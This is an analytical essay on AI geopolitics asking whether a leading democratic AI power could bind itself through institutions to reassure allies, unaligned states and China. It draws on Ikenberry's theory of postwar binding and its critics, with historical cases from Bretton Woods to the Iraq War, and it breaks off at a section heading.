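# Could a democratic AI leader bind itself so that other states accept its lead?

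## What is being proposed, and who would have to be reassured?

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence, and some American writers want democracies, led by the United States, to win that competition by a wide margin. The strongest version of their aim is AI preponderance, a lead in AI so large that no other state or likely coalition could match the leader's power. No country has AI preponderance today, but one would if its AI systems designed its weapons, ran its factories and broke into foreign computers so well that China and Russia together could not match its power.

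A decisive strategic advantage is more than preponderance. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026), who work at two AI policy institutes, use the term for a state's ability to secure the outcomes it prefers across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. A preponderant state may still have to fear a rival's nuclear missiles, but a state that could find and sink all of its rival's missile submarines before they fired, year after year, could more or less dictate terms. It is doubtful that AI could ever give a state this ability. Patell and Guest note that the attacker would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, and that many demanding technical conditions would have to hold. They worry that a rival government may act before the technical question is settled.

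Such a government could take preventive action, meaning sabotage or an attack to stop another state from gaining an advantage. Israel did this in 1981, when its aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor before Iraq had a bomb. The government could also turn to theft, most obviously of model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. If a spy copied the weights of a leading American model, the model could be run in a Chinese data centre, given enough chips, without China paying to train it.

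One proposed remedy is strategic restraint, in which a powerful state limits its use of power so that others will accept its position. A leader able to shut down a rival's power grid, for example, might promise not to. Institutional binding goes further by building the restraint into rules, joint bodies and mutual obligations that the leader cannot leave without harming itself. It might give allies seats on the board that controls its largest data centres, and sign a treaty under which they would stop supplying it with chip-making machines if it removed them from the board. The political scientist G. John Ikenberry holds that the United States bound itself in roughly this way after 1945. Reassurance is action meant to convince another state that nobody will attack or dominate it, such as pulling missiles back from a border and inviting the neighbour's inspectors to watch. Even sincere restraint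 may fail to reassure other states, because they can see the leader's capabilities more easily than its intentions.

### Two proposals from 2024

Two essays from 2024 developed the idea of a democratic lead in AI combined with an offer to other states. Both predate most of the models and policies that people argue about today, but later proposals still follow their outline.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Its geopolitical chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, discusses which countries will lead in superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the smartest humans. Aschenbrenner expected a lead of one to three years to be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technology was in the 1991 Gulf War, when the coalition lost 292 dead and Iraq 20,000 to 50,000. He thought an early safety treaty was fanciful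 because a country that cheated could gain a decisive advantage from a few months of secret work. He therefore proposed that the United States offer China and other adversaries a deal only once it was clear that it would "decisively win". The United States would guarantee not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with them. In return, they would accept a regime of non-proliferation and safety norms. His model was the nuclear bargain, in which states received help with civilian nuclear technology in return for not developing nuclear weapons, and American military power backed the arrangement.

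Aschenbrenner proposed making an offer to avoid a standoff or a last-ditch attempt by the losing side to sabotage the Western effort. But the offer's timing works against that aim. A rival would have to watch the lead grow for years without a promise, while sabotage could still work. Aschenbrenner noted in a footnote that there would be a big incentive to disable an enemy's computing clusters before it pulled irreversibly away. When the promise finally came, the state making it would have little left to gain by keeping it, which is the commitment problem in its simplest form.

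Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published his version in the October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He called it an "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming RAND paper. A coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, perhaps only a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling quickly and blocking or delaying adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority, which Amodei called the stick. The carrot was a share in AI's benefits for a widening group of countries, in exchange for supporting the coalition's strategy to promote democracy. As more of the world joined, the worst adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition and taking the same bargain.

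The two offers look alike, but only Aschenbrenner's would promise China non-interference, the point that matters most to a rival. Amodei promised benefits, and hoped for an "eternal 1991" in which democracies kept the upper hand. He also hoped that democratic governments would use superior AI to win the information war and to supply information and AI services that autocracies could not block. To the Chinese Communist Party, 1991 is the year the Soviet Union fell. One commentary on Amodei's essay is titled *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, and Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, reports that some people who favour the strategy privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". A wavering third country might find the entente attractive, but an official in Beijing could reasonably conclude that the target was his own political system.

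Events have not followed either plan closely. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked the forecasts in *Situational Awareness* against the record up to May 2026 and found that most of the technical ones were holding up, while most of the political prescriptions had not been followed. No coordinated democratic coalition had appeared.

### What Amodei changed in 2026

Amodei has restated his position several times since. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that a coalition of the United States and its democratic allies, if it achieved "predominance" in powerful AI, could both defend itself against autocracies and contain them. He wanted democratic intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He also wrote more than before about the danger that democracies would themselves abuse AI, and called for hard limits on domestic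 mass surveillance and propaganda, plus close oversight of autonomous weapons. These are real restraints, but they mostly protect the leader's own citizens and offer little to foreign governments.

The fullest version came in June, in Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. It proposes a coalition that would share chips and chip-making equipment among its members, coordinate their safety rules, spread AI's economic benefits and organise a common defence. Each member would keep "full authority over its own affairs", provided it rejected AI-powered repression. Less naturally aligned countries could join by meeting the standards, and ideally the whole world eventually would. The coalition would deny chips to outside states it considered adversaries, and Amodei wanted the disadvantages of staying out to be clear. The promise of sovereignty therefore applies to members. The plan for regimes that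 remain committed to repression is to "contain and outcompete" them.

In January, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", though he saw room for a slight moderation if export controls held the autocracies back. By September he had changed his mind, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. On December 6 he said that the American industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026). He put the chances of that at "very low" but thought it worth trying. He thought a more realistic option was a slowdown in which democracies constrain China with export and security measures while China limits its own development because AI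 threatens the Communist Party's rule. Jeong Seung-pil (2026), reporting in Korean for iNews24, adds that Amodei wanted any pause to be verifiable and called for international talks to limit military uses of AI such as biological weapons.

The talks and the pause would make China a party to an agreement, whereas the 2024 proposal had it joining late. The goal of a lead and the chip controls both remain.

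### How large the lead is

The American lead is a matter of months. In its May policy paper *2028* (2026), Anthropic put the best American models "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones, but conceded that such estimates are uncertain. Its figure deserves some suspicion because it competes with the Chinese laboratories and campaigns for tighter export controls. Drexel (2026) is sceptical of any lasting American dominance, but *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, written at the end of June, also has Chinese laboratories trailing "by just months".

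The gap in chips is much wider. Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps which found that Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. Because of that gap, Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if governments stop chip smuggling, close off Chinese access to foreign data centres and curb distillation, the large-scale collection of one model's answers to train another.

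In an ordinary technology, a lead of a few months would be nowhere near preponderance, but people disagree about whether AI is ordinary. Aschenbrenner argued that if AI systems began to do AI research themselves, progress could become so fast that a lead of only months would be decisive. Drexel doubts that such a breakthrough would be defensible, and points out that the American nuclear monopoly ended after four years, though many of the bomb's developers had expected it to last. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note a further argument, that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. If Drexel is right, the leader may never hold the kind of power that would need binding. But a rival cannot count on that, and for now it can still act on its fears.

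### Three audiences

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. The same question applies to other states, and they are unlikely to all react the same way.

Allies, the states under the leader's protection, fear both domination and abandonment. If their hospitals, banks and cyberdefences run on the leader's models, the leader can raise the price of those models or switch them off. But a leader with AI-built missile defences and swarms of drones may also see less reason to keep troops abroad or run risks for anyone else. Allies have some leverage. Anthropic itself credits companies in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, alongside American ones, for the chip lead, and denying chips to China depends on those countries' governments. A frightened ally can withhold that cooperation or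 pay for its own models, but it is very unlikely to bomb the leader's data centres.

Unaligned states fear dependence. Amodei wants staying outside the coalition to become "less and less attractive", and Anthropic wants American AI exported widely, in part to deny Chinese firms a foothold. A government in Jakarta or Nairobi may take this as a demand to commit permanently to one supplier. Chinese companies offer a cheaper alternative, and Drexel thinks they have the advantage in much of the Global South. Buying from them would replace one dependence with another, but having two sellers to choose from makes both treat the buyer better.

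The rival, in practice China, has to think about survival. Patell and Guest use the word "trampling" for the extreme case, in which the leader exploits a decisive advantage to threaten another country's existence. A government that expected this might accept even a risk of nuclear war to prevent it. The rival's fear therefore affects the risk of war much more than the other states' fears do, because China has the forces to attack and, if it believes the worst, a reason to use them that an ally or an unaligned state lacks. Rendall and colleagues observe that even groundless worries about a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Patell and Guest note that estimates of the likelihood of preventive war vary dramatically in the literature.

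The rival's fear rests on three beliefs: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on the way to one, and that it would use that advantage to trample others. Reassurance about intentions mainly addresses the third. That may be enough, because a government that doubts all three needs much less persuading to stay below the threshold of war than one that is certain of the first two.

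Private companies complicate reassurance. They build the American models, but Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo as an extension of American state power. When Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model to selected partners in April 2026, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst compared it to a Gatling gun mounted while China was still sharpening swords. A promise from Washington that left out the companies would probably not reassure these analysts. However, Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so some of the fear that reassurance is meant to address may not exist yet, and the leader's own conduct could create it.

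The risk of theft divides the audiences much less clearly than the risk of war does. An ally might steal as insurance against abandonment, and an unaligned state might steal to escape a supplier's terms. The rival has the strongest motive and the greatest means, and it can profit without stealing the weights. Aschenbrenner thought that the key algorithmic ideas behind a frontier model could be passed on in a one-hour call. Distillation requires many fraudulent accounts but no break-in. Anthropic quotes a former ByteDance researcher who described it as a shortcut that saves Chinese laboratories the expense of building their own data pipelines. This commercial motive already operates, even though the lead is only a few months and no decisive advantage is in sight. A rival that no longer feared conquest could therefore keep copying because it is cheap.

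The case for a self-limiting leader therefore depends on two questions. Can a state with a commanding lead in AI bind itself tightly enough that other states, especially its rival, have good reason to believe it? If it can, would they steal less?

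## How is binding supposed to make a dominant state acceptable?

The best-known theory of how a dominant state can bind itself comes from Ikenberry's work on what great powers do after they win wars. *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, published in *International Security* in 1998, sets out much of it. Realists, who explain international politics mainly by the distribution of power, had expected America's alliances to weaken once the Soviet threat was gone. The alliances had survived, and Ikenberry thought they would last because the United States had restrained itself and tied itself to its allies through institutions. His book *After Victory* (2001) applies the same reasoning to the peace settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945.

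In Ikenberry's account, a major war gives the winner a windfall of power. The old rules have collapsed and the other great powers are exhausted, so the winner can shape world politics more than any state could in ordinary times. In the late 1940s the United States produced 45% of the world's output, according to Ikenberry's essay *Getting Hegemony Right* (2001). The winner can dominate other states, using its strength to win every dispute over who gets what; it can abandon them and go home; or it can try to turn its temporary advantage into a lasting order that they accept.

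A French minister in 1945 could worry that the Americans would dictate France's trade policy, or that they would go home and leave France to face Germany and the Soviet army alone. A leading state that wants a lasting order therefore has to promise not to dominate weaker states or abandon them.

Ikenberry describes binding as a bargain. The leader gives up some immediate gains and accepts limits on how it uses its power. In return, weaker states agree to rules that suit the leader and that will still apply after its power starts to decline.

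*Democracy, Institutions, and American Restraint* (2002), a book chapter that develops the same argument, explains why each side might agree. A leader that expects to decline might accept restraint during its strongest years to establish rules that protect its interests later, provided the rules do not change whenever power shifts. Restraint also saves the leader money, because constantly rewarding and punishing other states is expensive.

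Ikenberry argues that a weak state has reason to accept the deal now, even though it could negotiate a better one by waiting until it is stronger. While it waited, it would have to bargain with the leader on power alone, and a country rebuilding after a war needs food and coal this winter more than it needs good trade terms in twenty years. If the leader's restraint is credible, the weak state can also spend less on protecting itself against domination or abandonment.

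### The bargain in numbers

An invented example shows when both sides would accept a binding agreement. Suppose a leader and a weak state can produce 100 units of gain in each of two periods. Without rules, the stronger state takes the larger share. In the first period the leader takes 80 but spends 10 on garrisons and threats, leaving it with 70 and the weak state with 20. By the second period the leader has declined, and it gets only 30 while the other state gets 70. Under a binding agreement signed at the start, the leader would get 60 and the weak state 40 in both periods, and neither would need garrisons.

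The weak state is poor and impatient, so the last column counts its second-period gains at half their value.

| | First period (leader / weak state) | Second period (leader / weak state) | Leader's total | Weak state's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules, leader declines | 70 / 20 | 30 / 70 | 100 | 55 |
| No rules, leader stays strong | 70 / 20 | 70 / 20 | 140 | 30 |
| Binding rules | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 | 120 | 60 |

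A leader that expects to decline prefers the rules, because it gives up 10 units now and gains 30 later, but one that expects to stay strong does better by dominating. Ikenberry likewise argues that a state that expects to remain preponderant for the foreseeable future has no incentive to conserve its power. In the example, such a leader would accept rules only if the garrisons needed for domination used up more than 20 units in each period.

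The weak state accepts because it is impatient. If it cared equally about both periods, it would refuse, since that would bring it 90 units in total and signing only 80. With these numbers, it signs if it values a unit of later gain at less than two-thirds of a unit today.

The other state's reasons for signing may not keep it in the agreement. Once the leader has grown weaker, the other state could abandon the rules and take 70 units instead of 40. The leader's investment is safe only if leaving would also cause the other state to lose more than 30 units. If the leader thought the rules had less than a one-in-three chance of surviving its decline, it would do better to take all it could at the start.

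The weak state has to worry about betrayal much sooner. Suppose the agreement requires it to disband part of its army, and a leader that then broke its word could take everything in both periods. Signing is worth 60 units to the weak state if the leader is honest and nothing if it is not, while refusing is worth 55, so the weak state would have to be about 92% sure the leader is honest before signing. If a broken promise only returned both states to where they would have been without rules, the weak state would lose nothing by signing and would need hardly any assurance. The assurance it needs therefore depends heavily on what it must give up before it learns whether the leader is sincere.

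### How institutions are supposed to hold the leader

Ikenberry's mechanisms are meant to provide that assurance. The most basic is a set of rules that are hard to leave. Earlier theorists, notably the political scientist Robert Keohane, had treated institutions mainly as contracts that give states information about one another and discourage cheating. Ikenberry accepts this but thinks institutions are "stickier" than contracts, because governments, companies and officials arrange their affairs around them.

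Institutions become harder to replace over time because a new one is expensive to set up, people have already learned how to use the old one, and other organisations have come to depend on it. Ikenberry compares this to Microsoft's hold on its customers, who stay whether or not they like the company, because everything they own runs on its software and switching would cost too much. By the same reasoning, a Japanese carmaker that has built its factories around sales to America has a stake in open trade, whatever its directors think of Washington.

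The comparison also shows that an institution is easiest to leave in its first years, before anyone has built much around it. In a postwar settlement, those are also the years when the leader is strongest and has the most to gain by leaving. Something else therefore has to keep the leader in the institution until leaving becomes harder.

One way binding might make a dominant state acceptable is by giving weaker states a say in its decisions. Some of this influence is formal, such as allies' seats on a joint council, but much of it is informal and depends on the leader's political system being open to outsiders. In *The nature and sources of liberal international order* (1999), Ikenberry and his fellow political scientist Daniel Deudney call the American version "penetrated hegemony". Power in Washington is divided among many offices, so a foreign government that fails to persuade one can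 try another. It can also use the press and the arguments between parties to follow policy as it takes shape, so it is less likely to be surprised.

Ikenberry thinks foreign lobbying is one of the American system's great strengths, since a government that can win arguments in Washington has less reason to resist American power from outside. He compares the United States to a corporation that attracts foreign investors by keeping honest books. The political analyst Pat Choate thought such lobbying was a scandal, and his 1990 bestseller *Agents of Influence* described how Japanese ministries and companies lobbied in Washington.

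Ikenberry's evidence includes a trade dispute. From 1993 the Clinton administration tried to make Japan accept numerical targets for imports, and threatened sanctions to make it buy more American cars. Japan's economy was in a slump and the Cold War had ended, so American leverage should have grown. Yet Ikenberry reports that Japan, helped by protests from the European Union, largely resisted. The case suggests that the United States found it hard to turn superior power into a better deal. But the dispute was over car sales between allies, and a government that fears for its survival would want stronger proof.

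Joint military structures restrain states more directly. The historian Paul Schroeder found that states often entered alliances mainly to control their partners, rather than to pool strength against an enemy. Deudney and Ikenberry point out that NATO members not only promise to defend each other but also plan their forces together and have set up an international command. An army that depends on allies for fuel, air cover and intelligence is hard to use without their consent. This dependence restrains a small member much more than the leader, which can usually supply all three for itself.

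Deudney and Ikenberry call the general practice co-binding, in which states "tie one another down by locking each other into institutions" that constrain them all. Realists expect a threatened state to arm itself and look for allies, whereas a state that practises co-binding brings the threatening state into a joint organisation. The European Coal and Steel Community is the clearest example. France and Germany had fought each other repeatedly, and both had relied on coal and steel to do so. France and West Germany pooled these industries with their neighbours, which made it much harder and more expensive for either to prepare for another war.

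Deudney and Ikenberry insist that co-binding is mutual, whereas empires bind their subjects without accepting comparable limits themselves. They think co-binding especially suits liberal states, which already divide power among courts, parliaments and regions, so an outside body that limits the government is less foreign to them. When co-binding works, it also helps a state stay liberal, because the state no longer needs the strong and autonomous apparatus that preparing for war would demand.

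Binding can be mutual without being equal. West Germany and Japan accepted constitutions that limited their armed forces to defence, and they gave up nuclear weapons, while the United States accepted nothing similar. Deudney and Ikenberry call West Germany and Japan "semi-sovereign" because of these restrictions.

### Why Ikenberry calls the order constitutional

In a country with a working constitution, the party that wins an election cannot send the army after its opponents or use the tax authorities to ruin them. The losers can therefore accept defeat and try again at the next election. Ikenberry thinks institutions can similarly lower the returns to power among states, meaning the gains a state can make from being stronger than others at a given moment. In the invented example, the leader's first-period share exceeds the weak state's by 50 units without rules and by 20 with them. The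 smaller gap gives the weak state less reason to fight over who is stronger.

He treats this as a matter of degree. An order that rests only on coercion, or only on a balance between rival powers, has no constitutional character, and no postwar settlement has fully matched his ideal. He concedes in the 2002 chapter that limits on power are never as clear or guaranteed between states as within them. A citizen can take an abusive government to court and expect officials to obey the ruling, but an ally that thinks the United States has broken its word has no comparable authority to turn to.

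### When binding should work

Ikenberry expects a postwar order's reliance on binding institutions to depend on the gap in power and on whether the states involved are democracies. He predicts more binding when the gap is wider, because a very strong leader can more easily give up immediate gains for later ones, and because weaker states have more to fear and so more reason to want an agreement. He also predicts more binding among democracies, because their commitments are harder to reverse and easier for other states to believe.

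After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, Britain was the leading power and tried to use institutions to restrain the great powers, including itself. A proposal for a general security guarantee failed. Ikenberry attributes this mainly to the states' inability to make binding commitments, most visibly in Russia, where foreign policy depended on the personal and eccentric views of Tsar Alexander I.

The Western victors of 1919 were mostly democracies, and President Woodrow Wilson had far more ambitious plans for international institutions. The European allies wanted an American security commitment. Ikenberry believes that a bargain was within reach and attributes its failure to Wilson's stubbornness, a poor use of American power and missed opportunities. He may be right about the history, but the case is less helpful as a test of the theory, because the bargain failed under conditions he considers favourable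 and he has to explain the failure by other causes.

In 1945 the American lead was much greater than in 1919, and greater than Britain's had been in 1815. The main partners were democracies or were becoming democracies under occupation. Ikenberry's theory predicts that binding would be greatest in this settlement, and it was. But a common enemy also appeared within a few years, and Ikenberry acknowledges that the Cold War makes the effect of the institutions hard to judge. He therefore gives considerable weight to what happened after 1991, when the enemy was gone but the alliances remained.

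As the invented example shows, his prediction about the power gap needs a qualification. A weak state gains most from rules when the leader will stay strong, but such a leader has nothing to gain by offering them. Ikenberry's later book *Liberal Leviathan* (2011) partly makes this point, arguing that America's position as the only superpower had weakened but not removed its incentives to bind itself, and that these incentives grow again if it expects to decline.

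This qualification matters a great deal for AI, because a government that expected to gain a decisive strategic advantage and keep it would have no decline to insure against. If AI also reduced the money and effort needed for surveillance and coercion, the government would save little by ruling through consent. A leader that expects its advantage to be brief, as Drexel expects America's to be, has much better reasons to bind itself.

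China poses a separate difficulty because Ikenberry's confidence in binding depends on democracies taking part, and China is not one. The case in his book that most resembles a settlement between Washington and Beijing may be 1815, when a liberal-leaning leader could not get binding commitments from autocratic great powers. Ikenberry did see some promise in American openness, and in *Getting Hegemony Right* he listed Moscow "and even Beijing" among the capitals where officials could find reasons to engage the United States instead of balancing against it.

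### What the United States gave up and what it kept

Between 1944 and 1951 the United States led the creation of the United Nations, the Bretton Woods economic institutions, NATO and a group of alliances in Asia. Ikenberry's *Power and liberal order* (2005) identifies two bargains in these arrangements. In the "realist" bargain, the United States gave its partners protection and access to its markets, and they gave it diplomatic and logistical support as it led the West. In the "liberal" bargain, it agreed to follow common rules and consult its partners, and they accepted its leadership. Only the liberal bargain depends on American restraint, since a state could protect its clients and buy their goods without accepting any limit on itself.

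In 1965 Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the Senate that the United States had more than 4,300 treaties and international agreements, each of which limited its freedom of action. That total is weak evidence of how constrained the country was, because an agreement on mail delivery counts as much as one on the use of an army. Ikenberry himself writes that the United States tried to bind other states while keeping itself as free as possible. It is therefore worth asking what the United States actually conceded in each institution.

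**Bretton Woods.** The monetary agreements that 44 countries reached in 1944 at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, created the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Ikenberry calls the agreements the first permanent legal and institutional framework for economic cooperation between states, with detailed obligations and quasi-judicial procedures for settling disputes. The State Department had wanted a postwar economy based on free trade, but the British and other Europeans feared another depression and wanted more room for governments to protect their economies. The Americans moved a long way from their original proposals to get agreement.

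The Americans also used their money as leverage. In 1946 they lent to Britain on condition that it make sterling convertible into other currencies, an arrangement that failed. They conceded a good deal on the rules of trade but gave up very little of their central position in the monetary system as issuer of the world's main currency. In *American power and the empire of capitalist democracy* (2001), Ikenberry explains that other countries tied their currencies to the dollar, so the United States could print money to fight wars abroad or spend at home while the others had to adjust. French President Charles de Gaulle complained bitterly about this in the 1960s. Most allies kept holding dollars, partly because they feared that the Americans would bring their troops home if the dollar collapsed.

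**European recovery aid.** When Secretary of State George Marshall offered aid to Europe in June 1947, the United States gave up money and some control over the plan's design. The diplomat George Kennan had argued in May that Europeans should acknowledge "responsibility and parentage" for the plan, partly because he expected powerful critics to blame the Americans for any failure. His colleague Charles Bohlen warned against appearing to force the American way of life on Europe.

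The aid also served American interests, so it is weak evidence of restraint. A CIA study from that year, which Ikenberry quotes, described economic collapse in Western Europe, followed by Communist governments, as the greatest danger to American security. But the aid did reassure European governments that the United States would not abandon them. According to the British official Oliver Franks, the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, thought first that the Americans would not retreat across the Atlantic as they had after the First World War, and only then of the money. Many European governments feared abandonment more than domination, and an offer of help can calm that fear much more easily.

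American support for European unity is more telling than the aid itself. According to Deudney and Ikenberry, the United States used the Marshall Plan to encourage joint European economic organisations, and it also backed political union. A state intent on domination would have preferred to deal with each country separately, because a united Europe could bargain harder. In East Asia the United States did deal with its allies one by one, in what Ikenberry calls a "hub and spoke" system, and he sees a hint of imperial method in it.

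**NATO.** With the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, the United States gave up its freedom to stand aside from a European war, which it had used in 1914 and 1939. Lord Ismay, NATO's first secretary general, said its purpose was to keep the Russians out, the Americans in and the Germans down. The three aims depended on one another. Western Europe needed German soldiers to face the Soviet army, but France would accept a German army only inside a larger force, with the Americans there to guarantee the arrangement. John McCloy, the senior American official in occupied West Germany, made it a principle that any German contribution to defence be an integral part of an international organisation.

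Ikenberry argues that a leading state that binds itself this way gives up some freedom of policy and gains cooperation without having to coerce it. The United States did accept joint planning and a lasting commitment of troops. But it kept the decision to use its own nuclear weapons, and an American general commanded the alliance's forces in Europe throughout the Cold War.

West Germany was much more tightly constrained. It regained its sovereignty under agreements that limited its military power and left the United States, Britain and France with continuing "rights and responsibilities". In the 1950s some people speculated that a Social Democratic chancellor might ask the Americans to leave. An official in the Eisenhower administration joked that the United States would respond by doubling its forces there.

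## Did the postwar institutions restrain the United States, and whom did they reassure?

West Germany's position fits the main criticism of Ikenberry's theory, which is that institutions bind weak members much more tightly than strong ones. The political scientist Randall Schweller made this criticism in *The Problem of International Order Revisited* (2001), a review of *After Victory*. He called the book a "hugely successful first step" in explaining how victorious powers use restraint, but doubted that bodies such as NATO could do much to limit the strongest state.

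In *Institutionalized Disagreement* (2002), an exchange with Jervis and Nau, Schweller argues that an institution cannot be both independent of strong states and able to bind them. If it depends on a strong state for troops and money, it can hold weaker members to the rules but is unlikely to act against that state. If it is independent, it lacks the power to enforce rules against a strong state. In the 1950s, American troops backed the limits on the West German army, but no country's troops backed those on the United States.

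Glaser (2019), in *A Flawed Framework*, adds that binding fails when the stakes are high. Breaking an agreement damages a powerful state's reputation and makes others less willing to cooperate with it later, but the state will accept that damage for a large enough gain. Suppose that a leader that broke its word would lose 10 units of benefit from cooperation each year for five years, or 50 in all. It would keep its word if cheating brought 20 units and break it if cheating brought 100. But governments usually care less about later losses. If the leader gave each year's loss half the weight of the year before, the total would be only about 19 units, and it would cheat even for 20.

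Weak states most need protection when the stakes are high, such as when a stronger ally might abandon them in a major war or use force against them. Schweller's examples are milder. President Eisenhower refused to support Britain and France in the Suez crisis of 1956, President Kennedy changed NATO's war strategy over allied opposition, and President Nixon opened relations with China without consulting Japan. Glaser thinks these cases show the United States acting alone but don't address the central question of whether allies could protect themselves from American power.

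Suez bears more directly on that question than he suggests. After Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt, the Eisenhower administration blocked British access to the International Monetary Fund during a run on the pound, and it relented once Britain agreed to withdraw. The United States thus used an institution that Ikenberry counts among the restraints on American power to pressure its closest ally. Eisenhower was also upholding the UN Charter's rule against aggression, so critics and defenders of the theory can both cite the case.

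### Did the Soviet threat do the work?

Glaser explains allied consent mostly by fear of the Soviet Union. In the invented bargain between a leader and a weak state, the weak state stood to lose everything if the leader broke its word, and it had to be about 92% sure the leader would keep its word before signing. If an enemy would take 30 units from the weak state outside the alliance, refusing is worth 25 units instead of 55, and 42% confidence is enough for the weak state to sign, even though the leader is no more trustworthy than before.

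Glaser also thinks Western Europeans believed that the United States had little wish to exploit them, partly because it was a democracy and partly because it had historically been reluctant to get involved in European security. On this view, they trusted American intentions before they had any institutions to rely on. His best evidence is that Britain and France wanted American power in Europe even before fear of the Soviet Union was firmly established. They opposed a purely European security organisation because they doubted it could restrain a rearmed West Germany.

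Ikenberry has conceded much of this. He wrote in a 2005 article that the actual restraints on American policy in Europe "were minimal", and that without the Cold War a formal alliance might not have emerged as it did. He still maintains in *After Victory* that the logic of mutual commitment predated the Cold War and was at least partly independent of it, which would explain why NATO survived the Cold War's end. Schweller explains NATO's survival differently. He argues that the Western democracies shared goals and did not expect American aggression, so their institutions lasted because they were at peace with one another.

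The political scientist Robert Jervis offers a better defence. Schweller looks at the moment of decision, when a government that wants to break a rule usually can. Jervis argues that institutions have much of their effect before then, by changing what a government wants and which tools it has. Officials get used to working with allies, interest groups form around an arrangement and defend it, and a government in a crisis cannot use weapons that were never built. West Germany, for instance, never acquired nuclear weapons, largely because NATO and its Nuclear Planning Group met many of its needs for security and status. Jervis finds a trace of the same process in Moscow, where the party ideologue Mikhail Suslov argued in 1981 that the Soviet Union had worked too hard for peace to send troops into Poland.

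Jervis nevertheless admits that American power and insularity let the United States resist much of this influence, and he finds Schweller more convincing than Ikenberry on that point. Schweller proposed a test of the disagreement. If institutions slowly reshape their members, states should break the rules less often over the decades, even while the leader declines. If institutions only reflect the leader's power, violations should increase as that power fades. American withdrawals from agreements in recent years fit Schweller's prediction better, though one country's record is weak evidence.

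Ikenberry (2018) also argues, in *Why the Liberal World Order Will Survive*, that international rules could outlast American dominance. He notes that both the United States and China accept some rules and reject others. The United States has not ratified the Law of the Sea Convention, and it is the only country that has not ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child. This selective acceptance may explain why the rules could survive American decline, but a state that can pick its rules is only lightly bound. In *Reflections on After Victory* (2019), Ikenberry treats the Iraq War and what he calls the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the postwar order as tests of his book's argument.

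In *World Out of Balance*, Brooks and Wohlforth recall that they once planned a paper on how the rest of the world constrains American power, but never finished it. They found that the main theories of international politics either did not imply strong constraints or had little evidence behind them in the American case.

### The dollar in 1971

Under the Bretton Woods system, the United States promised to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold at $35 an ounce. To keep this promise in the 1960s, it taxed American purchases of foreign securities and joined other central banks to hold down the price of gold. By the summer of 1971, foreign governments held far more dollars than American gold could cover. Keeping the promise would probably have required higher interest rates or lower spending a year before a presidential election.

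On August 15 Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold and put a 10% surcharge on imports. He consulted neither the allies nor the IMF. A working party of the GATT, the main trade agreement of the time, found the surcharge incompatible with American commitments. Treasury Secretary John Connally told his European counterparts that the dollar was "our currency, but your problem".

The allies had little choice but to bargain. In December they agreed to raise the value of their currencies against the dollar, the yen by almost 17%, and Nixon dropped the import surcharge. The United States never restored its promise to exchange dollars for gold. The IMF's members later amended its rules to permit the floating exchange rates that followed, so the rules changed to fit what the United States had already done.

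The episode supports Schweller on the main point. The rule influenced American policy for about a decade while it was affordable, and Nixon stopped following it when he found it too expensive. But he came back to negotiate and kept American troops in Europe. The allies lost money and some trust, but they had no new reason to fear for their safety.

### Iraq in 2003

In November 2002 the UN Security Council unanimously demanded that Iraq readmit weapons inspectors and disarm. The United States and Britain then sought a further resolution to support an invasion. France and Russia opposed it, so the United States and Britain abandoned the resolution and invaded anyway in March 2003.

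Allies could not stop the 2003 Iraq war, but they could make it harder and more expensive for the United States. Turkey's parliament refused to let about 62,000 American troops cross its territory, so the U.S. Army had to give up its plan for a large northern front. Other countries had paid about $54 billion of the $61 billion cost of the 1991 Gulf War. In 2003 the United States paid most of the cost itself. Ikenberry observes that Washington had to bargain for support country by country because NATO as a whole stayed out. Singapore, which backed the Bush administration's war on terrorism, received a free trade agreement.

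Ikenberry sees these costs as a reason for a powerful state to stay within the rules. They are real, but the administration knew about most of them in advance and invaded anyway.

Several prominent realists blame the Iraq War on liberal ambitions to spread democracy. Deudney and Ikenberry (2017) reply in *Realism, Liberalism and the Iraq War* that its chief architects, including Vice President Dick Cheney and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, wanted to preserve American primacy. These officials also hoped that defeating Iraq would show North Korea and Iran that the United States was willing to use force. If so, they meant the war partly to frighten rivals. North Korea's state news agency later cited Saddam Hussein's fate as a reason to keep nuclear weapons.

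Deudney and Ikenberry may well be right about the motives, but their answer gives little support to the theory of binding. The United States had belonged to its postwar institutions for more than fifty years, and a few senior officials with little respect for them could still take it to war. The allies' reaction is better evidence for Ikenberry. Germany opposed the invasion but let American forces use their bases on its soil, and no ally began arming against the United States. Although the United States had just ignored them, these governments did not expect to be its next target.

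### The offer to give up the atomic monopoly

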